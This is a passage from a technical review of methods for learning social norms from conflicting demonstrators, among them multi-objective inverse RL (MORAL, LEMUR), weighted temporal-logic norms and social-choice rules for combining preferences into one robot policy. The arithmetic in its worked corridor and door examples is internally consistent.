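where pᵢ is the distribution over trajectories that maximum entropy IRL assigns to demonstrator i. The proof is short. Each D(π‖pᵢ) equals the expected value of log π minus demonstrator i's reward, summed over the trajectory, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. Because the weights add up to one, the weighted total contains log π exactly once, minus the weighted sum of rewards. Making this as small as possible is the same as maximizing the weighted reward plus the bonus.

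When there is only one decision to make, the solution is to raise each demonstrator's probability for each action to the power of that demonstrator's weight, multiply the results for each action, and rescale them so that they add up to one. Suppose the robot reaches the door just before an older person. It can go first, wave the other person ahead, or hang back until the doorway is clear. One demonstrator follows order of arrival and another defers to age, but both sometimes hang back.

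| | Go first | Wave ahead | Hang back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator who follows order of arrival | 69% | 1% | 30% |
| Demonstrator who defers to age | 1% | 69% | 30% |
| Plain average of the two | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Policy from Theorem 3.1, equal weights | 18% | 18% | 64% |

The policy hangs back most of the time because both demonstrators tolerate it, though it is neither's first choice. If each demonstrator gave the other's favourite a probability of zero, the policy would always hang back. This handles a conflict of content much better than imitating one person at random.

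This approach has two limitations. First, the compromise has to be fairly common in the recordings. If each demonstrator hung back only 5 percent of the time and chose their favourite 94 percent of the time, the policy would hang back in about a fifth of cases and choose each favourite in about two fifths. Second, an action can have a low probability without being prohibited, so somebody who has never happened to wave a person ahead gets nearly the same veto as somebody who finds it insulting.

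In the corridor, the only choices may be left and right. The rewards of a left-keeper and a right-keeper then cancel out at equal weights, and any other weights favour one side.

The theorem describes an ideal case. In practice, the program rescales the rewards and the bonus, which makes the policy either more or less decisive than these numbers indicate.

### Emergency and Delivery

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two simulated grid worlds. In one, called Emergency, a robot has 75 steps to escort six lost people and use a fire extinguisher in the corner. A hand-written reward counts the steps the robot spends at the extinguisher. A second reward comes from 50 demonstrations by a program that only saved people. Another program answered 25 questions, always preferring the trajectory that saved more people and, in a tie, the one with more time at the extinguisher.

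The trained robot saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40.1 steps at the extinguisher. With only ten questions, it saved everyone consistently but spent less time at the extinguisher. The baseline, deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP), learns a single reward from comparisons alone. After 1,000 questions, the robot trained with DRLHP saved 5.62 people but spent only 12.3 steps at the extinguisher. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of separate rewards, because MORAL also had the demonstrations and the hand-written reward. Emergency also has only one demonstrator, so it involves no conflict between demonstrators.

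In Delivery, the robot has 50 steps on a larger grid with 12 places to deliver packages, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and 8 vases that break if it steps on them. One simulated demonstrator helps people and the other cleans, and both avoid the vases. Deliveries have a hand-written reward that ignores vases.

A program simulates the person who answers the questions, using a desired ratio of deliveries to people helped to tiles cleaned, such as 3:1:1. It converts each trajectory's three counts into shares of their total, then chooses the trajectory whose shares have the smaller KL divergence from the desired ones. Six deliveries, two people helped and two tiles cleaned match 3:1:1 exactly, so the program chooses this trajectory over one with counts of 3, 1 and 3, whose divergence is 0.13. A trajectory with counts of 3, 1 and 1 would match just as well with half as much done, so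 any incentive to get more done has to come from the rewards.

Peschl and colleagues trained a policy for every combination of 1, 2 and 3 in the three positions, which gives 27 combinations and 25 distinct ratios, using 25 questions per training run. Most of the policies came very close to the desired ratio, and few were worse than another policy on all three tasks. This result is stronger than it may seem because the questions led to weights under which the best policy had about the right mix, even though someone who cares about ratios doesn't choose by a weighted sum of rewards.

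The robot broke more vases when deliveries had more weight, as expected, since the delivery reward ignores vases. Some policies still avoided the vases while delivering a reasonable number of packages. Nobody had mentioned vases in the answers, so the robot could only have learned to avoid them from the two demonstrators.

DRLHP did worse here too, even with 5,000 questions. Its policies roughly followed the desired ratios, but MORAL's were better, and for two of the three ratios tested DRLHP did not learn to avoid breaking the vases. However, DRLHP had an odd target, because its simulated person preferred whichever trajectory came closer to MORAL's own average results.

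### Hostile and careless answers

In another test, Peschl and colleagues removed the delivery reward, kept the two learned ones, and gave 25 hostile answers, each favouring the trajectory with more broken vases. The robot still broke fewer vases as training went on.

Both demonstrators' rewards are lower for trajectories that break vases, and the weights can't be negative, so no weighted sum of the two can favour breaking them. In the corridor, left-keepers and right-keepers both avoid collisions, so a prankster who answered the questions could change which side the robot keeps to but could not make it walk into people. Peschl and colleagues point out that this protection requires every reward to support the safe behaviour. For the same reason, if all the demonstrators share a bad habit, such as never making way for wheelchairs, even honest answers can't remove it.

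In the vase test, carelessness did more damage than hostility. When the simulated person answered 10 percent of 50 questions at random, the policies strayed much further from the desired ratios, though larger shares of random answers made the results only slightly worse. Even with 30 percent random answers, deliberately chosen questions gave slightly better results than randomly selected questions with no random answers. Asking 50 randomly selected questions worked worse than asking 25, possibly because the policy's own trajectories offered too little variety.

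Random errors are easier to handle because they tend to cancel out. But people's actual mistakes may all be biased in the same direction, for example if they judge a trajectory mostly by how it ends.

### One policy for each set of answers

Each MORAL training run uses one set of answers to learn one policy from conflicting demonstrations. The plot of the Delivery results shows policies spread over the possible trade-offs because MORAL was run separately for each of 25 ratios, with 625 answers and 200 million simulated steps in total. Each policy is preference-dependent, meaning it is right for one setting of the weights, so an engineer who wants a different setting has to train again. The 2026 method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoids this by training a single network that takes the weights as an input.

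MORAL also requires each recording to be labelled with the person who made it. In Delivery, learning one reward took 6 million simulated steps, so learning rewards for 100 people would take 600 million, and 100 weights would have to be determined from 25 questions. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that a separate reward for each person may not be feasible with large datasets, and suggest learning one for each type of behaviour instead. If the recordings were sorted into groups first, the corridor would need only two rewards.

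All the participants in these experiments, including the demonstrators, were programs. A program that maximizes the number of people saved gives much cleaner recordings than a person would. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn more generally that rewards learned from behaviour may separate the best behaviour from everything else but fail to rank the rest. MORAL asks people to compare these suboptimal behaviours, especially early in training.

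The most serious limit is that one person answers the questions on everyone's behalf. If that person keeps left, the robot will keep left. The engineers could spread the questions over all 100 people, but the formula would treat the answers as coming from one person who can't decide. Suppose 60 people prefer a trajectory that scores (2, 0) and 40 prefer one that scores (0, 2). The best-fitting weight on the first reward is 0.60, but the same vote would give a weight of 0.55 if the trajectories scored (4, 0) and (0, 4). How much the size of the majority affects the weight depends on the scale of the rewards, so a fair way to combine people's wishes would have to come from outside the method.

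### Trade-offs that no weights reach

If all the weights are positive, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that was better for one demonstrator and no worse for the others would have a higher sum. But some Pareto-optimal policies don't maximize the sum for any choice of weights. The policies that do maximize it for some weights make up the convex coverage set, and a method that only adjusts linear weights can't find any others.

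Suppose the robot must follow one fixed rule at the door. Going first scores 10 with one demonstrator and 0 with the other, waving people ahead scores 0 and 10, and hanging back scores 4 with both. Hanging back is Pareto-optimal among these three rules. Its weighted average is 4 whatever the weights are, while the better of the other two always averages at least 5. Even if the person answering preferred hanging back every time, the weights would still select going first or waving people ahead.

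Tossing a coin between the extremes gives each demonstrator 5 on average, which is better than hanging back, so the restriction matters less if the robot may act at random. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), shows that linear weights can miss Pareto-optimal policies when policies are deterministic, and cites earlier work showing that linear weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy when policies are random. But the weights then give poor control. In the door example, the robot always goes first if the first demonstrator's weight is above one half, and always waves people ahead if it is below. At exactly one half, both rules and every mixture of them tie. MORAL's bonus for unpredictability would smooth out this jump, but only by making the robot's behaviour more random.

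If someone is better off whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives can be the best policy for them. For two demonstrators, it is enough to choose between two deterministic policies with a biased coin.

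Whether a coin toss is better than hanging back depends on what the scores leave out. The scores are averages, which hide how people are treated in each encounter. Half the time, the robot insults the older person or annoys the one who arrived first, and both might prefer a robot that is reliably a little slow.

Qiu and colleagues recommend combining rewards with Tchebycheff scalarization instead. It ranks policies by their largest weighted shortfall from the best score possible for each demonstrator. With equal weights, hanging back is the best of the three fixed rules, because it falls 6 short for both demonstrators while each of the others falls 10 short for one. They proved that varying the weights with this method can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, deterministic or random, and with better control. MORAL could in principle use this method, but Theorem 3.1 would no longer apply.

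### What later work has changed

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to MORAL, changes both of its stages. It learns a reward for each of several teachers from comparisons instead of demonstrations, and keeps updating those rewards as the policies improve. One training run then produces six policies, which put different weights on the teachers' rewards and share their experience. Each teacher picks the policy they like best, so nobody has to say how to weigh the teachers.

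Adikari and colleagues also ran MORAL on four simulated control tasks that are harder than grid worlds, using a stronger training algorithm than the original. On a hopping robot, its performance peaked midway through training and then declined. They attribute this to MORAL's rewards, which stay fixed after the first stage, so a policy that develops new behaviour relies on scores that nobody checked for that behaviour. Peschl and colleagues had already found a sign of this problem, because training a new policy on the learned rewards reduced performance. In a running task, MORAL's weights also collapsed, and the change of training algorithm was not the cause.

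Of the methods tested, LEMUR performed closest to a version that was given the teachers' true rewards. But the scoring favoured LEMUR over MORAL, because each teacher's result came from whichever of LEMUR's six policies was best for that teacher, while MORAL had to satisfy both teachers with a single policy. The results are therefore good evidence that frozen rewards are a weakness, but weaker evidence about how well either method finds a compromise.

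The new method needs many more answers. It used 3,900 comparisons per teacher by default in the running task, although 260 were enough for adequate policies. The standard version is also given the exact trade-off that each simulated teacher applied to each comparison, which no engineer would know for a real person. Without that information, it still learned useful compromises, but its scores were somewhat lower and less consistent.

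It seems necessary to train policies specifically for the compromises. Adikari and colleagues trained one policy for each teacher, then blended the two networks' parameters. The halfway blend earned only about a third as much, by either teacher's standard, as blends close to one of the original networks.

In a small test with people, two of LEMUR's authors acted as teachers, one preferring a fast run and the other a calm, low-effort one. Each answered 200 questions in under half an hour, and the resulting policy combined features of both styles. They knew the method and followed written instructions about what to prefer, so the test shows that LEMUR can learn from human answers, but not how ordinary people with real disagreements would respond.

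Letting each teacher choose a policy works well if each of them has their own robot, but the people in the corridor share one.

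## Norms written as logical rules with learned weights

MORAL's learned rewards are neural networks, so an engineer who sees a weight of 0.6 on one of them can't tell from the network which norm that weight supports. An alternative is to write each norm as a readable logical rule and learn only the rule's weight from the demonstrations.

### Rules about time

Many norms concern the order of events. Whether the robot may go through the door can depend on who got there first, and a reward based on the current state can't express that unless the engineers thought to record it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds words about time to ordinary logic. Three of them are enough here:

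- G p ("always p") means that p is true now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually p") means that p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q ("p until q") means that p stays true until q becomes true.

"Never collide" is G ¬collision, where ¬ means "not". Deference to age could be

G (older person waiting → (robot stays out U older person is through)),

or "always, if an older person is waiting at the door, the robot stays out until that person has gone through".

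Standard algorithms turn each formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks the history needed to check the rule. The planner adds the automaton's state to the robot's own, so engineers don't have to work out in advance which parts of the past matter.

### The cost of breaking a rule

A planner could look for the policy most likely to satisfy every rule. But if the rules conflict, that probability is zero for every policy, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, let the robot ignore a norm at some time steps and pay for each one. The violation cost of a course of action τ under norm φ is

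Viol(τ, φ) = the smallest possible sum of γᵗ over the ignored steps t,

where deleting the ignored steps from τ must leave a sequence that satisfies φ. With a weight wᵢ for each norm φᵢ, the total cost is

w₁Viol(τ, φ₁) + w₂Viol(τ, φ₂) + ...,

and the robot follows the policy with the lowest expected total.

One example is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Its norms have weights of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 for keeping people from injury. When the robot finds a puddle that will dry in three steps, the penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming up the water, so it waits. When it finds broken glass, a person has a 12.5 percent chance of walking in at each step. The penalty for leaving the glass for even one step is at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001,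 so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

In the last scenario the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. If it does so and then leaves the glass where it is forever, the cost is

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96,

where 0.8 is the probability that the call is still going on when the robot arrives. This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

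That choice depends on the discount factor as well as the weights. With γ = 0.999, the total penalty for never cleaning up would be about 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz doubt that later violations should count for less. One alternative is to use the average penalty per step over an endless run, but that ignores any violation that eventually stops.

The formula also measures how bad a violation is by how long it lasts. This is reasonable for a robot that blocks a doorway, since blocking it for ten time steps is worse than for one, but much less reasonable for an insult or a collision. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that real moral norms probably don't work this way.

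### Inferring the weights

In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz reverse the problem. The engineers supply a list of candidate norms, and the program looks for weights that explain the recordings. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one.

The program first lists every action that the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. It treats these actions as permissible and gives them equal probability. It then predicts what a norm-following agent would do under a given set of weights, giving each action a probability proportional to exp(−β × expected violation cost). With a large β, the action with the lowest expected cost gets nearly all the probability. Finally, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the KL divergence between the two policies, summed over the situations the demonstrator reaches.

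They tested this on a 3-by-3 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell, the "good" cell is at the top left, and the "bad" cell lies between them. One norm is always to be in the good cell (weight w₁), and the other is never to be in the bad cell (weight w₂). A move succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions. The best behaviour depends on the ratio w₂/w₁:

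| Ratio w₂/w₁ | Best behaviour | Demonstrator's ratio | Recovered ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.82 | Go straight through the bad cell | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Go around through the centre | 3 | 2.1 |
| 9.5 to 14 | Go around by the right-hand edge | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Above 14 | Give up on the good cell | 15.7 | No weight on w₁ |

The first threshold reflects the detour through the centre, which keeps the agent out of the good cell for two extra steps. Avoiding one step in the bad cell is therefore worthwhile if that step matters roughly twice as much as a step in the good cell, or slightly less once slips and discounting are included. The last threshold reflects the risk of staying in the good cell, where an agent slips into the bad cell and spends about one step there for every 14 in the good one. If the bad cell matters more than about 14 times as much, the good cell isn't worth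 that risk.

In the first three cases, the recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy in every cell, including one where the program had never seen the demonstrator act. The weights were inaccurate because any ratio of weights between two thresholds produces the same behaviour. In the fourth case, the policy was wrong in some cells. The program also had two distracting norms to choose from, and it gave a weight of 0.066 to one of them, "never be in the good cell". Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that β was too small. An engineer could find this error by reading the list of weights, which would be harder with a neural network.

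### Two demonstrators with different weights

The method assumes a single demonstrator. Kasenberg and Scheutz did not report testing it on recordings pooled from several demonstrators, but one can infer the result from their formulas.

Suppose one demonstrator's ratio is 1 and another's is 3. Their policies differ only in the starting cell, where the first goes up and the second goes right. The program counts both moves as permissible and gives each a probability of one half. To match those probabilities, the two moves must have almost equal costs, because with the β of 150 used in the test, a difference of 0.02 makes the lower-cost move 20 times as likely. The costs are equal only at the threshold, so the program would infer a ratio near 1.82, which neither demonstrator holds. A small error in either direction would then determine whose path the robot takes.

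If the ratios were 1 and 11.5, no weights would fit. The starting cell would again require a ratio near 1.82. But in the next cell along the bottom row, the second demonstrator keeps going right, which is best only if the ratio is at least 9.5.

The method also discards the size of each group, because it records only whether anyone took an action. It would give the candidate norms "always keep left when you meet someone" and "always keep right when you meet someone" equal weights whether the split was 60–40 or 99–1. One person who went right by mistake would count as much as 99 who went left. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't distinguish who chose what, but it does keep the proportions.

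A sensible remedy is to sort the recordings into groups first, then infer each group's weights for the same list of norms. In the door example, the engineers might then see that both groups give some weight to deference and to order of arrival but rank them differently, or that one group gives deference no weight.

### Where the rules come from

A person has to supply the candidate norms, or a program has to search for them. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, describes a search that scores each formula on its simplicity and on how much less the recorded behaviour violates it than random behaviour does. The second score excludes rules that nobody could break. The search returns a range of formulas, from simple ones that fit loosely to complicated ones that fit well, and someone has to pick one. Kasenberg left learning several norms together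 with their weights to future work.

The number of candidate rules grows quickly. With 50 basic facts about the corridor, the single pattern "always, if p, then not q until r" allows 117,600 of them. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) cites a proof that learning temporal rules from examples is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little avoid most of the search by learning much simpler rules. If the demonstrators always take the same action in a situation, the program marks that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it marks each action as permitted. It marks anything it has not seen as forbidden.

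In a simulated supermarket, this method found a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 places where the robot had a choice on its way to the shopping baskets. This left the robot little to learn, so it reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. Maximum entropy IRL took about 50 hours on the same small task.

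However, most of those "obligations" are probably just steps on an efficient route. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action can look obligatory merely because it is the best one. They also compared two complete shopping trips and extracted more general rules: get a basket, put food in it, pay, and leave. Paying is a social norm, but the other rules mostly describe what shopping involves.

This method does not capture disagreement between demonstrators. Scheutz and Little assume that everyone follows the same norms, so if two people act differently, neither action can be obligatory. In the corridor, once one demonstrator kept right, keeping left would change from an obligation to one of two permitted options. The robot could then choose whichever side was quicker, although all 100 demonstrators care which side people take.

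*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) keeps conflicting rules and lets one override another. It trains a simulated car and looks for moves that the car favours but expert drivers never make. A second program generalizes these into readable rules, such as "stay on the road", and the car receives a penalty for breaking them. When new recordings showed drivers avoiding a pothole, the system learned a rule against entering it. Newer rules carry larger penalties, so the car briefly left the road to get past the pothole. This works for exceptions discovered later, but with two groups of demonstrators it could favour whichever group the engineers recorded last.

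A robot can also learn a rule from one sentence. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learns from direct instructions as well as examples. If its owner forbids it to touch her things but has already let it move some of them, the program looks for a narrower version of the rule that fits both the instruction and the earlier examples.

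### Conflicts between stated norms

When people state their norms, a program can look for conflicts before anyone acts. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, writes a norm as D(b, c), where behaviour b has the status D (obligatory, impermissible or optional) in context c. The program also knows how behaviours are related. A duty to cook vegetables implies a duty to cook, and a ban on cooking implies a ban on cooking vegetables. It can therefore find three types of conflict where contexts overlap:

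- In a direct conflict, the statements give the same behaviour incompatible statuses, as in "do not cook" and "you may cook".
- In an indirect conflict, one behaviour is a special case of the other, as in "do not cook vegetables" and "you may cook in the kitchen".
- In an intersecting conflict, the behaviours only partly overlap. "Do not cook in the kitchen" and "you should help" conflict when someone in the kitchen needs help with the cooking.

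In a direct conflict, the later statement replaces the earlier one. A later, narrower statement can also create an exception. If Karli first forbids her friend to cook vegetables and later asks for help cooking them, the friend should help, but still may not cook peppers alone. When a ban and a permission only partly overlap, the ban applies to the overlap, whichever came first. Olson proved that these results follow from the relations between behaviours and the order of the statements. This makes it unnecessary to add a separate principle that specific rules override general ones, as many earlier systems do.

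*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) uses a simpler version to check an assistant's plans against one person's wishes. Sharing private information is forbidden until that person permits it. Even "you must share my health conditions with my children" only permits the assistant to share them and does not make it do so.

Letting the latest statement prevail makes sense for one person who changes her mind, but among 100 people it would let the last speaker decide for everyone. Olson has a separate theory for populations, in which the order of statements must not matter and no single person may override the rest. It gives less weight to statements that may be insincere, such as those of a barista whose boss has just scolded him. Disagreement lowers confidence in the result, but the result is still one belief for the whole population, so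 a 60–40 split would look like uncertainty about what "the corridor" believes. Olson thinks the two theories should be combined but does not yet know how.

The definitions also don't cover the report's simplest conflict, between "keep left" and "keep right". Both are obligations, and they concern different behaviours, so their statuses aren't incompatible. Someone would have to restate "keep right" as "do not keep left" for the definitions to apply. Kasenberg and Scheutz define a conflict as two obligations that the agent can't fulfil together, which covers this case directly.

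### What readable rules are worth

Methods like MORAL keep a separate reward for each demonstrator, so they can detect when two rewards favour different actions. Scheutz and Little therefore go too far when they argue that agents trained on rewards can represent only a choice of action, not a conflict. But separate rewards don't identify what the demonstrators disagree about. A robot with explicit rules could explain that it let an older woman through first because it gives deference more weight than order of arrival, and someone who objects would know which weight to dispute.

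Once a rule is explicit, a planner can also follow it reliably. In NormGym, Li and colleagues gave the hidden norm to a conventional planner, which completed every errand without a violation. GPT-5.6 Sol was less reliable even when given the norm.

Engineers can also add a rule that a model could never learn from the recordings. In a traffic example from *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026), a classifier trained on recordings of law-abiding drivers never flagged a car that entered a crosswalk on a green light while a pedestrian was crossing, a situation no driver in the recordings had faced. The paper's own model learns from the same recordings plus one written rule, which it can apply to situations missing from the recordings.

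The main practical obstacle is computation. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, each norm multiplies the number of states the planner has to consider and doubles the number of ways to keep or ignore norms at each step. Ten norms whose automata have three states each would multiply the states by 59,049 and give 1,024 combinations at every step. For this reason, Kasenberg and Scheutz call their method impractical for real systems.

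LTL also has no operators for obligation and permission. It can require the robot to keep left, but it can't express the difference between "you may go right" and the absence of any rule. Neufeld, in a dissertation on norms and reinforcement learning, also finds LTL too limited for normative reasoning.

A subtler problem is that the program can only choose from the candidates it is given. If the real norm is to let anyone who looks unsteady through first, and the list contains only age and order of arrival, the program will probably attribute the behaviour to age, producing a rule that is easy to read but wrong. Explicit rules are therefore most useful for a handful of norms that people can already name, such as who goes through a door first, and poorly suited to norms that few people could put into words, such as how much room to leave when passing a stranger.

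## Choosing one policy for people who disagree

A corridor has one rule of the road, so the robot can't follow a different policy for each person who uses it. Even if the engineers knew the reward function of each of the 100 demonstrators, they would still need an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning several people's standards into one collective choice. The obvious one is to add up everybody's rewards and train the robot on the total, which economists call the utilitarian rule.

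### Why adding up rewards fails

Suppose each of 60 left-keepers gets a reward of 1 when the robot keeps left and 0 when it keeps right, and each of 40 right-keepers gets the reverse. Keeping left earns a total of 60 and keeping right earns 40, so a robot that maximizes total reward keeps left. Doubling the right-keepers' rewards raises the total for keeping right to 80, and the robot switches sides. The right-keepers still behave the same way, because doubling a reward doesn't change which behavior is best under it.

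*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares the scale of a reward to a currency, since converting an agent's dollars to cents gives it no reason to act differently. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's behavior either. Different versions of a person's reward therefore fit the recordings equally well, but the total depends on which version the engineers add to it.

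How consistently people follow a norm does not by itself show how strongly they care about it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose more consistently when the difference in reward is larger, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out in a review of travel research that large rewards with a lot of noise produce the same choices as small rewards with little noise. Someone who always keeps right may care a great deal about sides, or may just be attentive. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in programs that train their policies against each other. Programs that receive equal attention can still have unequal influence, because those that optimise harder count for more.

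The engineers could first put everyone on a common scale, but there are several to choose from. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the weights that different people put on the criteria for allocating donor hearts. It scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to one, and notes that the weights themselves could add up to one instead.

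The way each person's weights are scaled can change the result. Suppose one person cares only about speed, another cares equally about speed and courtesy, and a new rule for the door would reduce speed by one unit and increase courtesy by 2.7 units. If each person's weights add up to one, the first person loses 1 and the second gains 0.85, so the new rule produces a total loss of 0.15. If the squares of the weights add up to one, the first person still loses 1, but the second person's weights rise from 0.5 to about 0.71 and her gain rises to 1.20, so the new rule produces a total gain of 0.20.

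Multiplying people's rewards instead of adding them removes the effect of scale, because doubling one person's numbers doubles the product for every option. The product is called Nash welfare. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses it to choose a random mixture of possible statements. In the corridor, if the robot keeps left with probability x, the product is x⁶⁰(1 − x)⁴⁰, which is largest at x = 0.6. However, the best x also depends on where the zero of each person's reward scale is. If every left-keeper's reward goes up by 1 for both sides, which we couldn't detect from any recording, the best x falls to 0.2.

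### What Arrow's theorem rules out

One response is to ignore the numbers and use only people's rankings. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has a price. In the now familiar version of his theorem, which dates from the second edition of his book on the subject, no rule for ranking three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
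- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- It ranks A above B if everybody does.
- Its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- It does not simply follow one person, the "dictator".

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help if everyone has a separate scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Rules that meet the conditions become possible once people's welfare can be meaningfully compared in some way. Utilitarians need to compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, while egalitarians, who want the worst-off person to do as well as possible, need to compare how well off people are.

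*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies Arrow's theorem to AI. A reward fitted to several people's comparisons is an aggregation rule, so it violates at least one of Arrow's conditions, and designers usually don't say which. The Bradley–Terry score amounts to an unintended Borda count, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

### Policies as points in a shape

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, looked for voting rules that work on whole policies. In principle, each person could rank every policy by its expected reward, and any voting rule could combine the rankings. But even a corridor with 20 states and four actions has too many policies to rank, with about a trillion deterministic ones and infinitely many randomized ones. Alamdari and colleagues therefore measure the size of a set of policies instead of counting the policies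 in it.

They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the long-run share of time that the robot spends in state s taking action a. (A discounted version gives early steps more weight.) Person i's average reward is then

Jᵢ = Σ d(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a),

a plain weighted sum over all states and actions. The possible occupancy measures are the ones that satisfy a few linear conditions. No share is negative, the shares add up to one, and the robot enters each state as often as it leaves it. Together they form a polytope, a shape with flat sides that usually has many dimensions. Each point in it corresponds to a policy, which one can recover by dividing d(s, a) by the total time spent in s.

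A person's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies she likes no better than that one. A rank of 0.8 means there is an 80% chance that she likes a randomly chosen policy no better. Doubling her reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change her ranks, because her preferences between policies stay the same.

In the simplest version of the corridor, the robot chooses left with probability x at the start of each meeting, and right otherwise. The polytope is then the line segment from 0 to 1. A left-keeper's rank for the policy is x, and a right-keeper's is 1 − x.

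### A proportional veto and a guaranteed rank

Alamdari and colleagues adapt two fairness standards to this shape. One is the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced around 1980. It lets any group veto a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the population. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) sets out the original definition, under which 60 people out of 100 can veto five options out of ten, and the other 40 can veto three.

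A group that makes up a share g of the people can block a policy if some set of policies has more than 1 − g of the volume and all the group's members prefer every policy in the set to the one being blocked. The core contains the policies that no group can block. In the corridor, the left-keepers prefer every policy with a higher x, so they can block any x below 0.6. The right-keepers can block any x above 0.6, so the core contains only x = 0.6.

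Earlier work by Chaudhury and colleagues on a different problem implies that the core always contains at least one policy, up to a small tolerance. To find one, the program takes each of the n people in turn and cuts off the part of the remaining shape that the person likes least, removing just under 1/n of the original volume. After the last cut, it picks the remaining policy with the highest total reward.

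The other standard is quantile fairness. A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone's rank for it is at least q. Alamdari and colleagues proved that a policy with q = 1/e, or about 37 percent, always exists, however many people there are and whatever they want.

The proof uses the polytope's centre of mass, or centroid. Because a person's average reward is a weighted sum, the policies she likes exactly as much as the centroid policy form a flat cut through the centroid. In 1960 Branko Grünbaum proved that such a cut leaves at least (d/(d + 1))ᵈ of a convex shape's volume on each side, where d is the number of dimensions. This fraction is 1/2 for a line and 4/9 for a triangle, and it falls towards 1/e, or about 37 percent, as d grows. So everybody likes the centroid policy at least as well as about 37 percent of all policies. The argument applies to each person separately, so the number of people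 doesn't matter.

No higher guarantee is possible. Suppose three people each object to a different one of three actions and don't mind the other two. Whatever the robot does, it takes one of the actions at least a third of the time, and the person who objects to that action gives the policy a rank of at most 4/9. With more actions and people, the limit approaches 1/e. (The example in *Policy Aggregation* gives each person one favourite action instead. This seems to be a slip, since with three actions an even mixture would then have a rank of 5/9 for everyone.)

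The centroid policy ignores people's preferences, so a much better policy may exist. The "max-quantile" rule looks for the highest q that some policy achieves for everyone. To test a value of q, a program calculates the reward each person needs for a rank of q, then uses linear programming to check whether a single policy gives each person at least that reward. If one does, the program tries a higher q, and otherwise a lower one.

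### Voting on whole policies

Familiar voting rules can also be used to choose a policy. Plurality chooses the policy that the most people rank highest. Approval voting counts how many people give a policy at least a certain rank, such as 0.9. Borda count adds up everyone's ranks.

These rules can be hard to compute. For example, a building might have many doors, each disputed by two people who both want the robot to favour them there. A policy is best for someone only if it favours them at every door they dispute, so no policy can be best for two people who dispute the same door. The plurality winner is best for the largest group of people with no disputes among themselves. Finding such a group is the maximum independent set problem, which is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the best possible number of supporters.

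Approval voting is easy when the required rank is at most 1/e, since some policy then satisfies everyone, but NP-hard when it is above 7/8. Nobody had settled how hard Borda count is, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect it is NP-hard too. The max-quantile policy is still guaranteed at least 37 percent of the highest possible Borda score, because everyone gives it a rank of at least 0.37 and no rank can exceed 1.

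The rules give different results even in the simplest corridor. The table shows how often the robot would keep left under each rule, starting from rewards of 0 and 1.

| Rule | 60 left-keepers, 40 right-keepers | The same, with right-keepers' rewards doubled | 99 left-keepers, 1 right-keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (highest total) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Egalitarian (highest minimum) | 50% | 67% | 50% |
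| Nash welfare (highest product) | 60% | 60% | 99% |
| Plurality or Borda count | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Proportional veto core | 60% | 60% | 99% |
| Max-quantile | 50% | 50% | 50% |

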